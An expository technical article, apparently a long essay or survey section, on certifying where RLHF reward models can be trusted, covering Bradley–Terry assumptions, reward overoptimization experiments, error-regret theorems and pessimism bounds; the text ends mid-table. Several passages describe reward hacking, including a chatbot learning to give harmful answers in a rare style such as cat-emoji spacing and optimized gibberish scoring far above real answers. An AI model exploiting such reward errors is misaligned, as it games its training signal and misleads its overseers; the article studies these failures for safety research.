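# Certifying Where a Learned Reward Can Be Trusted from the Data It Was Rated On

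## Learned rewards, rated data and what a certificate would have to say

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how good people would judge a response or an action to be. Developers train it on behavior that people have rated, then use its scores in place of human ratings, because an optimizer needs far more judgments than raters can supply. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. The judgments represent some underlying quality, the true reward, which the model only approximates. Optimization pushes the policy (the rule that gives a probability to each possible response) toward the responses that score highest, which may be unlike anything the raters saw. A certificate would identify a region where the scores can be trusted and show that the optimizer stays inside it. How hard that is depends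 on how much ratings determine about the true reward, which is less than one might expect.

### From ratings to scores

Raters mostly compare. They see a prompt and two responses, and they mark the better one. The usual bridge from such choices to numerical scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). It gives every item i a score r(i) and sets

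P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 means raters split evenly. A gap of 1 means 73% choose the higher item, and a gap of 2 means 88% do.

People who use the Bradley–Terry formula rarely state what it assumes about raters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it by assuming that each response has a fixed utility, and that a rater comparing two responses adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between the two biases is assumed to follow a logistic distribution across raters. The noise in the labels is then disagreement between people, and the true reward is the fixed utility. But such a utility may not exist. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices. Fang and colleagues note that n items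 have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, while Bradley–Terry has n−1 free parameters to fit them. With four items, three parameters have to fit six probabilities.

In a language model pipeline, the score comes from a network r that takes a prompt x and a response y. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optization) then adjusts the policy's weights to raise the score. Best-of-N sampling instead draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, points out that the standard model returns a single number with no error bar. The score therefore doesn't show whether a response is of a familiar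 or unfamiliar kind.

### Four responses and two comparisons

Both the formula and the loss contain only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes neither. This is harmless as long as comparisons link all the items, but not when the comparisons fall into separate groups.

Suppose a prompt has four responses, where A and B are in prose and C and D are bulleted lists. Many raters compare A with B, and 73% choose A. Many compare C with D, and 88% choose C. Nobody compares prose with a list. These ratings determine only that r(A) − r(B) = 1 and r(C) − r(D) = 2. The scores A = 1, B = 0, C = 2, D = 0 fit, and so do A = 1, B = 0, C = −8, D = −10. Both sets assign the same probability to every rating collected, but best-of-4 sampling returns C under the first set and A under the second.

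Statisticians represent comparisons as a graph, with items as points and comparisons as lines. The data determine score differences within each connected piece of the graph, but not the offset between pieces. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, say that when the graph is disconnected, "no amount of data" will settle the ranking between items in different pieces. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) credits the requirement of a connected graph to Kendall in 1955.

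If raters also compare B with C, the gap between A and C can be estimated by adding the gaps along the path, but the variances of those estimates add up too. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) relates the worst error in the scores to how efficiently information travels through the graph, so two large groups linked by only a few comparisons are still poorly compared, even though the graph is connected.

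Real preference data are much closer to the toy case than to a tournament. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the same formula: ranking models in a public chatbot arena, which had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, and reward modeling, which typically has N/2 comparisons for N responses because each response appears once. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes on the order of N log N comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) built a dataset of 300 disjoint response pairs for each of 1,000 prompts, so its comparison graph consists of 300,000 disconnected pairs.

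With one label per pair, the data show which item should score higher but not by how much, even inside an island. The loss on a single comparison is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and under 0.01 at a gap of 5, so the fit always improves as the gap widens. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group beats some item in the other. An isolated pair with one label fails that condition. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, notes that regularization and the smoothness of neural networks keep the gaps finite in practice. The size of the gap in such a pair therefore depends on the network and how it was regularized.

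The network represents each response as a vector of features and learns a score as a function of that vector, so similar responses get similar scores. In the linear case, as Sun and colleagues explain, this amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. Suppose the only feature is length, and A, B, C and D have 100, 50, 400 and 300 words. Both comparisons now imply the same slope, 0.02 points per word, which puts both pairs on one scale. C outscores A by 6 points, and the model predicts that over 99% of raters would choose C over A.

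Now add a feature that is 1 for a list and 0 for prose. It has the same value on both sides of every rated comparison, so it cancels, and any weight fits the ratings equally well. At a weight of −10, A beats C by 4 points. The weight that training settles on depends on regularization and the starting point. *ResponseRank* describes the same problem for reward models in general, where a comparison between a poem and code "is not grounded" if poems were compared only to poems and code only to code.

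This argument has two limits. First, most datasets never compare responses across prompts, so each prompt has its own free offset, but this doesn't affect the policy, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt shifts every policy's average equally. Free offsets do harm when they are between kinds of response to the same prompt. Second, a well-trained network can still guess well. The proxies that Aouad and colleagues trained on isolated pairs picked out better responses on 128 new prompts, with gains that grew with the number of comparisons, in line with a joint law for preference data and divergence. In their theoretical model, however, which has no features and treats true rewards as independent draws, a response outside the compared set keeps its prior mean whatever the labels are. Any generalization beyond the rated items therefore depends on the assumption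 that reward varies with the features in a learnable way. A certificate has to state that assumption and how far beyond the rated items it holds.

### What "checked" can mean

There are at least four ways to read the phrase "where the reward was checked", and people slide between them.

The narrowest certificate covers only the exact responses that raters saw. It needs no generalization, but an optimizer almost never reproduces one of those responses word for word.

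A wider reading uses the support of the data distribution, meaning everything that the process behind the data could have produced with nonzero probability. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, apply it token by token. They count a response as supported if every token in it has nonzero probability under the next-token distribution of the reward model's training data. To test this boundary, they gathered responses from training runs, paired them with the initial model's answers to the same prompts, and used a stronger reward model as the judge. The smaller reward model agreed with the judge on 75.91% of supported pairs and 58.10% of unsupported ones, where chance would give 50%. The boundary clearly tracks reliability, but it does not bound the error, since the smaller model still disagreed with the judge on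 about one supported pair in four. A language model's output layer also gives every token some probability above zero, so a working test needs a cutoff that someone has to choose.

A third reading is the region of high density, where rated examples are plentiful. A fourth is the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex set that contains every rated point in some feature space. Chemists have argued over these two for years. In 2004 the OECD adopted principles requiring a model that predicts a chemical's properties from its structure to have a defined "applicability domain". Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) compared ranges, hulls, distances and densities as ways to define this domain in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*. They note that the hull method cannot detect empty regions inside the hull. Density methods can, because they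 keep only the region that holds a chosen share of the probability.

A case with length as the only feature shows how far the readings come apart. Say the model that wrote the rated responses produces 30 to 80 words most of the time and 450 to 550 words otherwise, except that once in a million draws it writes 1,000. Raters saw plenty of the short and long responses and none of the very long ones. Three new responses then come out like this:

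| New response | Exact rated item | Support | High density | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 words, wording not seen before | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 250 words | no | no | no | yes |
| 1,000 words | no | yes | no | no |

The right reading depends on what one assumes about the reward. If the true reward and the model's score are both linear in the features, then the error at any point in the hull is a weighted average of errors at rated points, and it cannot exceed the largest of them. Under that assumption the 250-word response is safe. It is not safe if readers hate middling lengths, and one could not tell this from the ratings. Density is a more natural fit for the usual statistical guarantees, which control average error under the distribution of the data and so are most informative where the data are dense. Support alone gives a guarantee only in the limit of unlimited ratings,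 where even a one-in-a-million response is eventually rated.

Sahigara and colleagues also compared the prediction error outside the boundary with the error inside, a simple check that can also be applied to reward models. If the model predicts the excluded cases better than the included ones, the boundary is in the wrong place.

### The gold-reward experiment of 2022

Everything so far concerns a fixed set of responses. The standard demonstration of what happens when the policy changes is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels cost too much to follow the true reward through a whole optimization run, so the paper used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, in place of human raters. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the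 higher gold score as preferred. Gao, Schulman and Hilton held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-N, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

They measured how far the policy had moved by the KL divergence from its starting point, which is the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities of the responses that the new policy produces. For best-of-N this has a closed form, log N − (N−1)/N. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

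- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N,
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the early gain and β the rate at which it decays. Both curves rise, peak and fall while the proxy score keeps climbing. In the best-of-N case the peak is at d = α/2β, and the curve returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times what it was at the peak. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β and more data generally helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size barely beat chance.

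If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on the proxy still raises the gold reward, but only by a fraction Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of the proxy's gain. Such noise alone therefore doesn't explain why the gold score falls rather than levels off. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to responses drifting out of the proxy's training distribution. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the rated data, the proxy rewards length without limit, including past the point where it stops helping. This was an interpretation in 2022, since they did not measure the drift. Dai and colleagues later measured it in a similar setup, with a gold model built on Llama3-8B, and found that the share of unsupported responses rose as training went on.

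The experiment also gives a reason not to use distance to judge whether a policy is still within the checked region. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable gain, and Gao and colleagues warn that a well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little divergence. Penalizing the divergence acted like early stopping, in that the policy stopped sooner on the same curve instead of reaching a better one, although they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

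Later work has found the pattern elsewhere. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. Later work also shares the limits of the original design. The gold model is itself a model, so it may share blind spots with proxies of the same family. The setup also leaves out any gap between what raters mark as better and what people want.

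### The parts of a certificate

A certificate for a learned reward needs three things. The first is a membership test, which uses the rated data to decide whether a response is in the trusted region, without access to the true reward. The second is an error bound inside that region. Scores are defined only up to a constant, so the bound has to apply to differences between scores. For any two responses to the same prompt in the region, the difference between their learned scores must be within some ε of the difference between their true scores. The third is a proof of confinement, which shows that the optimized policy produces responses outside the region with at most a small probability δ.

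Together they give a guarantee in a few lines. Write e(y) for the model's score minus the true reward. Inside the region e varies by at most ε. Suppose that scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and B, and that the reference policy, the one where optimization started, also has at most δ of its probability outside. Then the average of e under the two policies differs by at most ε + 2Bδ, and so

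true improvement ≥ scored improvement − ε − 2Bδ.

With B = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the true gain falls short of the scored gain by at most 0.7. If δ grows to 0.2, the maximum shortfall rises to 4.5, which would exceed most improvements worth having. The guarantee also depends on the bound B. Reward models have no natural ceiling, so someone has to clip their scores and also assume a ceiling on the true reward.

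Theorems can establish the error bound and the confinement, but only under assumptions about the reward, such as linearity, that nobody can fully verify from the ratings. Measurements on fixed data can help evaluate the membership test by showing whether errors really are larger outside a proposed boundary, as the 76% and 58% of Dai and colleagues do. However, they report averages, and the responses in a fixed dataset do not change in response to the score. Experiments that optimize a policy and then score its responses with a gold model provide evidence about confinement, and they can also show that an error bound is false. The bound was wrong if the gold reward drops by more than ε while every response passes the membership test and the proxy score rises. A gold reward that keeps rising is evidence only about that proxy and that optimizer, over the distance they covered.

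## Worst-case theorems: low error on rated data does not bound regret

Training gives a reward model a low average error over the rated data, but a certificate needs a bound on the error everywhere in its region, which is a stronger condition. In most uses of machine learning a low average is enough because new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, but here the optimizer chooses the new cases. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines which data distributions make a low average error sufficient for a good policy. Any distribution that covers every case works if the error is small enough, but the required error is far below what anyone could reach or check.

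### Regret and safe data distributions

The paper works with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a policy picks an action a in each state s and collects a reward R(s, a). For a chatbot, the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the process ends after one step. The return J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. Regret puts the policy's shortfall on a scale from 0 to 1:

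Reg(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J).

The best possible policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. A policy with regret 0.1 is a tenth of the way from the best to the worst.

Let D be the distribution of rated state-action pairs, R the true reward and R̂ the learned reward. Define the error of R̂ as the average of |R̂ − R| over D, divided by the range of R. Fix an allowed error ε and an allowed regret L. Fluri and colleagues call D safe if, for every R̂ with error at most ε, every policy that is optimal for R̂ has regret below L. Otherwise D is unsafe, which means that some R̂ has error at most ε but an optimal policy with regret of at least L. They call this failure error-regret mismatch.

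This definition measures error as an expectation over D, as if raters had already judged unlimited samples, so more ratings from the same source can't make an unsafe distribution safe. The definition also ignores how likely training is to produce any particular R̂, and most of the dispute about these results is over that choice.

### The permitted error

The paper begins with positive results. If D gives some probability to every state-action pair, then for any L above zero there is an ε that makes D safe (Theorem 3.1). As ε shrinks, R̂ has to approach R everywhere, and at some point the two rewards share their optimal policies. Theorem 4.1 extends this to regularized training, where the policy maximizes its learned return minus λ times a penalty for leaving a reference policy. The allowed regret is that of the reference policy, so the theorem guarantees only that training improves on that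 policy. It also assumes that the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalized true reward.

Proposition 3.2 gives a value for ε. The distribution is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range J / range R) · min D(s, a) · L,

where range J is the gap between the best and worst returns and min D(s, a) is the probability of the rarest state-action pair. In a one-step problem with a single prompt, the discount drops out and the two ranges cancel, which leaves min D · L/√2. Suppose the rarest response has probability one in a million and the allowed regret is 0.1. The permitted average error is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁶/1.41, or about 7 in 100 million. Longer problems don't loosen this, because range J is at most range R/(1 − γ).

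The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, and a small example shows why. Let the best response have reward 1, the worst 0, and the one-in-a-million response 0.9. A reward model that scores the rare response at 1 and gets everything else right has an average error of 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁷. The rare response ties for the top score, so a policy that always produces it is optimal for the learned reward, and its regret is 0.1.

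No ordinary test set would reveal that mistake. A sample of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing the rare one, and a 95% chance of including it requires about three million. The problem is much worse for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token responses, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰, and the permitted error shrinks in proportion.

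### How a bad policy hides in thin data

In practice, developers train until the error looks low rather than choosing ε to suit the rarest response. Proposition 3.3 covers this case, with ε and L fixed in advance. D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε under D.

To construct a reward model that fails, the proof takes the true reward and changes it only on the pairs that the bad policy visits, setting each to the maximum true reward. No pair's error exceeds the range of R, and the changed pairs make up less than ε of the data, so the average error stays below ε. The bad policy receives the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal for the learned reward.

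Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Raters mark down harmful answers, and the reward model learns to do the same. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in different languages or with every space replaced by a cat emoji, and some of these styles will rarely appear in the rated data. A reward model could score harmful answers in one of these rare styles highly with almost no increase in its training error, and optimizing against it could then produce a chatbot that gives harmful answers in that style.

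Adding the missing style to the data fixes only that style. By Corollary 3.4, every data distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε policies with regret of at least L and no two of them visit the same state-action pair. The policies have to share a total probability of 1, so at least one of them gets no more than ε. For an allowed error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. This is consistent with Theorem 3.1 because ε can depend on the distribution in the theorem, while the corollary fixes ε before the distribution is chosen.

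Training on comparisons does not avoid this problem. The paper shows that when a reward model's average error is small, as the definition requires, its loss is also small on several common training objectives, including the one for comparisons.

### Penalties and the standard RLHF recipe

A penalty for leaving the reference policy makes a bad policy harder to reach, since the bad policy's learned reward has to outweigh the penalty. Theorem 4.2 shows that the penalty changes the threshold but doesn't remove it. D is unsafe if some deterministic policy with regret 1 visits only pairs whose total probability under D is at most ε/(1 + C). The constant C depends on the problem, the penalty and its weight λ, but is always finite.

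An example with one prompt shows how small the average error can be when the optimal policy almost always gives a bad response. With the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R̂(y)/λ), where π_ref is the reference policy, R̂ is the learned reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Let true rewards run from 0 to 1, set λ to 0.1, and suppose a response has true reward 0 and reference probability one in a million. If the reward model scores this response at 2.85 and every other response correctly, the optimal policy produces it more than 99% of the time, though the average error under π_ref is less than 3 in a million. With a penalty ten times stronger, the score has to reach 19.5, but the average error is still only about 2 in 100,000. The average error shrinks as the response gets rarer, because the score needed to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically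 while the response's weight in the average falls in proportion to its probability.

Theorem 6.1 states the matching result for RLHF, with Bradley–Terry comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy. If every prompt has at least one response with low true reward and a reference probability below an explicit threshold, the data distribution is unsafe whichever prompts the developer selects. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet this condition, because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

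Part of that condition is easy to compute. Anyone with access to the reference model can multiply token probabilities to find how likely the model is to write a given response, and raters can judge whether the response is bad. But checking every prompt is not feasible, and the theorem can only show that a distribution is unsafe, so a search that finds no suitable bad response does not show that the data are safe.

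### An exact test that needs the true reward

For training without a penalty, Theorem 3.5 shows that there is a matrix M such that D, written as a list of probabilities, is safe if and only if every entry of M·D exceeds ε · range R. The safe distributions therefore form a convex region with flat sides.

A single prompt with three responses shows what the matrix contains. Call them good, middling and bad, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and let the allowed regret be 0.8, so that only the bad response has to be ruled out. A reward model can put it at the top by raising its score to 1, by moving both it and the good response to 0.5, or by lowering the other two to 0. The data are safe if each of these changes costs more than ε:

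- D(bad) > ε
- 0.5 D(good) + 0.5 D(bad) > ε
- D(good) + 0.5 D(middling) > ε

With ε at 0.1, a dataset that is 60% good, 35% middling and 5% bad fails the first condition, while a split of 45%, 35% and 20% passes all of them. Safety here requires plenty of bad behavior in the data, which sampling from a well-behaved model does not produce.

The coefficients in these conditions are differences between true rewards. In longer problems, they also depend on how actions lead from state to state and on which deterministic policies have regret of at least L. Fluri and colleagues derived a formula for the matrix M and an algorithm to compute it, which they ran in toy environments, but they call the computation infeasible in most realistic settings. It also requires knowing the true rewards, and someone who knew them well enough to compute M would have little use for a reward model.

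### Would a trained network make this mistake?

All these results cover every reward model that fits the data, including ones that no training run would produce. The model in the proof of Proposition 3.3 matches the true reward everywhere except for a spike on one rare style. But a network that has learned to mark down harmful answers in forty languages will plausibly do the same in a forty-first, because it represents harmful answers similarly across languages. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, leave open how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from error-regret mismatch, and describe their results as "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

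Still, trained reward models do have spikes. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Random strings of tokens score −3.42 on average, reference answers by GPT-5 score 17.48, and nonsense found by optimization scores 43.78. The typical unfamiliar input scores low, as the optimistic view predicts, but the inputs that optimization finds are not typical. The search used no KL penalty and deliberately left natural language, so it shows that such errors exist but not that ordinary RLHF would reach them.

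Whether an optimizer gets there is a separate matter, and the theorems assume that it always does, since they consider only policies that are fully optimal for the learned reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient training, which raises the learned reward in small steps. They proved that reward errors confined to a set of outputs hardly affect the policy up to time T, provided the starting policy gives that set a probability of at most

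2η / (Δ · exp(10B²T)).

Here η is the permitted difference between the policies trained on the learned and true rewards, Δ is the largest reward error, and B is the largest norm of an output's feature vector. An output's influence on each step is scaled by its probability, so a rare output grows slowly even if its score is very large. The guarantee weakens quickly with longer training. With B and Δ at 1 and η at 0.01, the set's probability can be at most about 9 in 10 million for T = 1, but only 4 in 100 billion for T = 2. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a linear softmax policy, which is much simpler than a language model.

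Best-of-N has a similar and simpler protection. If the misjudged responses have a total probability of one in a million, a thousand draws include one of them at most 0.1% of the time. Both arguments depend on the combined probability of all misjudged responses. This can be large even when each one is rare, as almost every long response from a language model is.

The biases of trained networks cannot rule out the worst case when it is taken over true rewards instead of learned ones. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this for any method of learning from numerical ratings. If the best function in a given class has mean squared error ε on the data, and C caps how thinly the data cover relevant behavior, then for every learner some true reward forces regret on the order of √(Cε), plus a term for limited samples. With C = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the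 paper's construction has an error of 0.14 on pairs that make up 0.5% of the data. So a bias that helps with some true rewards must hurt with others. However, the construction adds prompts as the number of ratings grows, so that no prompt gets enough ratings. It therefore does not show that a fixed set of prompts would stay unlearnable however many ratings were collected.

Restricting the available policies also might not prevent reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues about pairs of reward functions. A pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. If the available policies include an open set, such as every policy within some small distance of a given one, then a pair is hackable unless both rewards rank all the policies identically or one is trivial, meaning that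 it rates every policy the same. For a finite list of policies, other unhackable pairs generally exist. Choosing among ten saved versions of a model therefore differs in kind from adjusting its weights freely. The theorem does not quantify the loss of true reward from a bad change, which may be very small when the learned reward is nearly right.

### Smoothness, and why ratings cannot confirm it

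A smoothness assumption would rule out the spike. Suppose each response is a point in some feature space, and the reward error R̂ − R changes by at most K per unit of distance. If the error at a rated response is at most ε, then it is at most ε + Kd at any response a distance d away. This bound is a certificate of the kind described earlier, and its region contains every response close enough to a rated one.

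Smoothness also means that a large error on one response forces errors on nearby responses. With K = 2, an error of 1 on some rare style implies an error of at least 0.5 on every response within a distance of 0.25. If 1% of the rated data lies that close, the average error is at least 0.005, about 70,000 times the 7 in 100 million that Proposition 3.2 permits. A test set of moderate size would have a fair chance of exposing it. In the cat-emoji example, the guarantee depends on whether the network gives the odd answer features close to those of the same answer in plain text. It also depends on the true reward being smooth in those features, which is doubtful when adding "not" to a medical instruction reverses the advice but barely changes the features.

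Stronger assumptions about the shape of the reward can support guarantees further from the rated data. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, assume that inputs are Gaussian and that the true reward is a polynomial, bounded above, of the input's position along one hidden direction. Every input at the same position then has the same true reward, so other inputs can provide information about a rare one. Under these assumptions, a two-layer network can find the direction and fit the polynomial, and they bound how far the resulting policy falls short in true reward. In their analysis, low average error under the reference distribution does not by itself control the policy's value, so they weight the fit toward the high-reward inputs that the optimized policy will reach.

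Ratings can refute such an assumption but cannot establish it. Two nearby responses with very different ratings would show that a proposed smoothness constant K is too small. If no such pair turns up, the true reward may still drop sharply between the rated responses, because a reward with the drop and one without it would produce the same ratings.

Statisticians face a precise version of this problem when they estimate a curve on an interval. An estimator can adapt to the curve's unknown smoothness and reach the best possible rate, but the smoothness itself remains "not accessible for the statistician" (*On adaptive inference and confidence bands*, 2012). No error band can be both reliable for all such curves and as narrow as each curve would allow, because a curve may look smooth at the scale of the data and be rough below it. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*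 (Bull, 2011) shows that such bands become possible if we assume the curve is about as rough at fine scales as at coarse ones. It also shows that the curves this assumption excludes have probability zero under a natural way of drawing curves at random.

Bull's data cover the whole interval, so the assumption only has to extend coarse-scale patterns to finer scales. Preference data can leave out entire kinds of response, and for those there is no coarse pattern to extrapolate from. A similar assumption about human preferences therefore doesn't justify concluding that a reward which looks smooth where people rated it is probably smooth elsewhere.

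## Theorems on pessimism: penalizing rewards the data leave uncertain

The worst-case theorems assume that the learned reward is optimized without adjusting for uncertainty, so a high score on a rare style of answer counts as much as one backed by thousands of ratings. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed dataset without trying new actions, has a standard remedy called pessimism, which subtracts a bound on the error from each estimated reward and optimizes the result. The optimized policy is nearly as good as any policy whose behavior the data cover well, even if they cover everything else badly. The proof takes three inequalities, and the hard part is finding an error bound that is both valid and small.

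### One lucky rating

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a dataset made up mostly of the best action, which always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the other actions gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and some of them appear only once. If one of those single draws is 1, that action has the highest average in the dataset, and picking by average yields an expected reward of 1/4 instead of 1/2. The paper proves that for every dataset size from 500 up, there is a problem in which the best action supplies over 90% of the data and picking by average still loses almost 0.3 in expectation.

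*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this effect spurious correlation. The error in each action's average is zero in expectation, but the choice of action depends on these errors, so the chosen action's error tends to be positive.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract

b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / 2N(a) ),

where A is the number of actions, N(a) is how often action a appears and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Suppose there are two kinds of response and δ is 0.05. A kind with 900 ratings that average 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.05, which leaves 0.45. A kind with a single rating of 1 gets a penalty of 1.48 and ends up at −0.48. But with 25 ratings that average 0.9, the rarer kind would have a penalty of only 0.30 and would win with 0.60. Rare behavior can still come out on top if it has enough ratings for its average to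 survive the penalty.

### The proof

Let r(y) be the true reward of a response y, r̂(y) the estimate and Γ(y) the penalty. The penalty is valid if |r̂(y) − r(y)| ≤ Γ(y) for every response at once, which Jin and colleagues require with probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw of the dataset. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the average of r̂ − Γ. Then for any comparison policy π,

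J(π̂) ≥ E_π̂[r̂ − Γ] ≥ E_π[r̂ − Γ] ≥ J(π) − 2E_π[Γ].

The first step holds because r̂ − Γ never exceeds r, the second because π̂ maximizes the average of r̂ − Γ, and the third because r̂ is at least r − Γ. So π̂'s average reward falls short of π's by at most twice the average uncertainty Γ on π's responses. In problems with several decisions in sequence, the bound adds up the uncertainties along π's path.

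Without the penalty, the same reasoning gives a shortfall of at most E_π[Γ] + E_π̂[Γ]. The second term is the average uncertainty under π̂, the policy the optimizer chose, and optimization tends to make it large. Pessimism replaces that term with another E_π[Γ], so the bound becomes 2E_π[Γ], which doesn't depend on π̂.

The first inequality is useful on its own because the developer can compute its right-hand side. If the penalized reward of π̂ averages 0.62 and raters gave the reference policy's responses an average of 0.55, then π̂ is better by at least 0.07, apart from sampling error in the 0.55. This assumes numerical ratings with a fixed zero. Comparisons need a baseline instead, as discussed below.

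### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

Coverage coefficients express uncertainty as a property of the dataset. Rashidinejad and colleagues define the coefficient C^π of a policy π as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often π visits the pair and how often the data contain it. A policy that always gives a response making up 2% of the data has a coefficient of 50. Single-policy coverage requires C^π to be modest only for the comparison policy, while all-policy coverage requires it to be modest for every policy, including one that always gives the rarest response. If that response has probability one in a million in the data, the largest coefficient over all policies is at least a million. The same small probability shrank the permitted error in the bound of Fluri and colleagues.

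For a single prompt, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the penalized choice loses at most 2√(C log(2A/δ)/N) against an action with coefficient C, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once N is at least 8C log(1/δ). With 100 possible responses, 100,000 ratings and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.06 against a response that makes up a tenth of the data. The bound rises to 0.58 for a response that makes up a thousandth of the data, which is of little use on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound doesn't depend on how well the data cover the other 99 responses.

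They also proved that no method can improve on √(C/N) by more than constant and logarithmic factors when C is at least 2. When C is below 2, the best action makes up over half the data, and copying the most common action fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in N. No setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases. With two or more prompts, however, pessimism is near-optimal for every C, even if C is unknown. With S prompts, the loss is on the order of √(S(C−1)/N) + S/N, and the S/N term comes from prompts whose best response never appears in the data. A language model receives far more distinct prompts than anyone has rated, so S exceeds N and this bound guarantees nothing. Any useful guarantee has to use ratings on some prompts to draw conclusions about others.

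*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a single-policy guarantee as a "theoretical certification" that an algorithm is robust to poor coverage. The guarantee also ensures that the trained policy is never much worse than the policy that produced the data, whose coverage coefficient is 1. Methods without pessimism typically need all-policy coverage. The paper also proves that single-policy guarantees are impossible for general preferences, where raters' choices need not follow from any set of scores.

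### Linear rewards and the ellipsoid

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends pessimism to rewards learned from comparisons. The paper assumes that the true reward is θ·φ, where φ is a known vector of d features, such as the last hidden layer of a pretrained language model, and θ is an unknown vector of weights. Maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model gives an estimate θ̂. The data covariance Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the rated pairs, where x is the difference between a pair's two feature vectors. Σ is large in directions where raters compared responses that differ a lot.

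With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around θ̂:

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ) ≤ f².

Here λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible, and f shrinks roughly as 1/√n with the number of comparisons n. The lowest reward that any θ in the ellipsoid gives to a response, relative to a baseline feature vector v, is its estimated reward minus

Γ = f · √( (φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v) ).

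Zhu and colleagues apply this penalty to a policy's average feature vector, which costs no more than averaging the penalties of its responses.

Suppose there are two features, Σ is diag(100, 1) and λ is negligible. Rated pairs then typically differ by 10 units in the first feature and by 1 in the second. A step of one unit costs 0.1f in the first direction and f in the second, ten times as much. Let f be 0.5 and let both estimated weights be 0.5:

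| Features relative to the baseline | Estimated reward | Penalty | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
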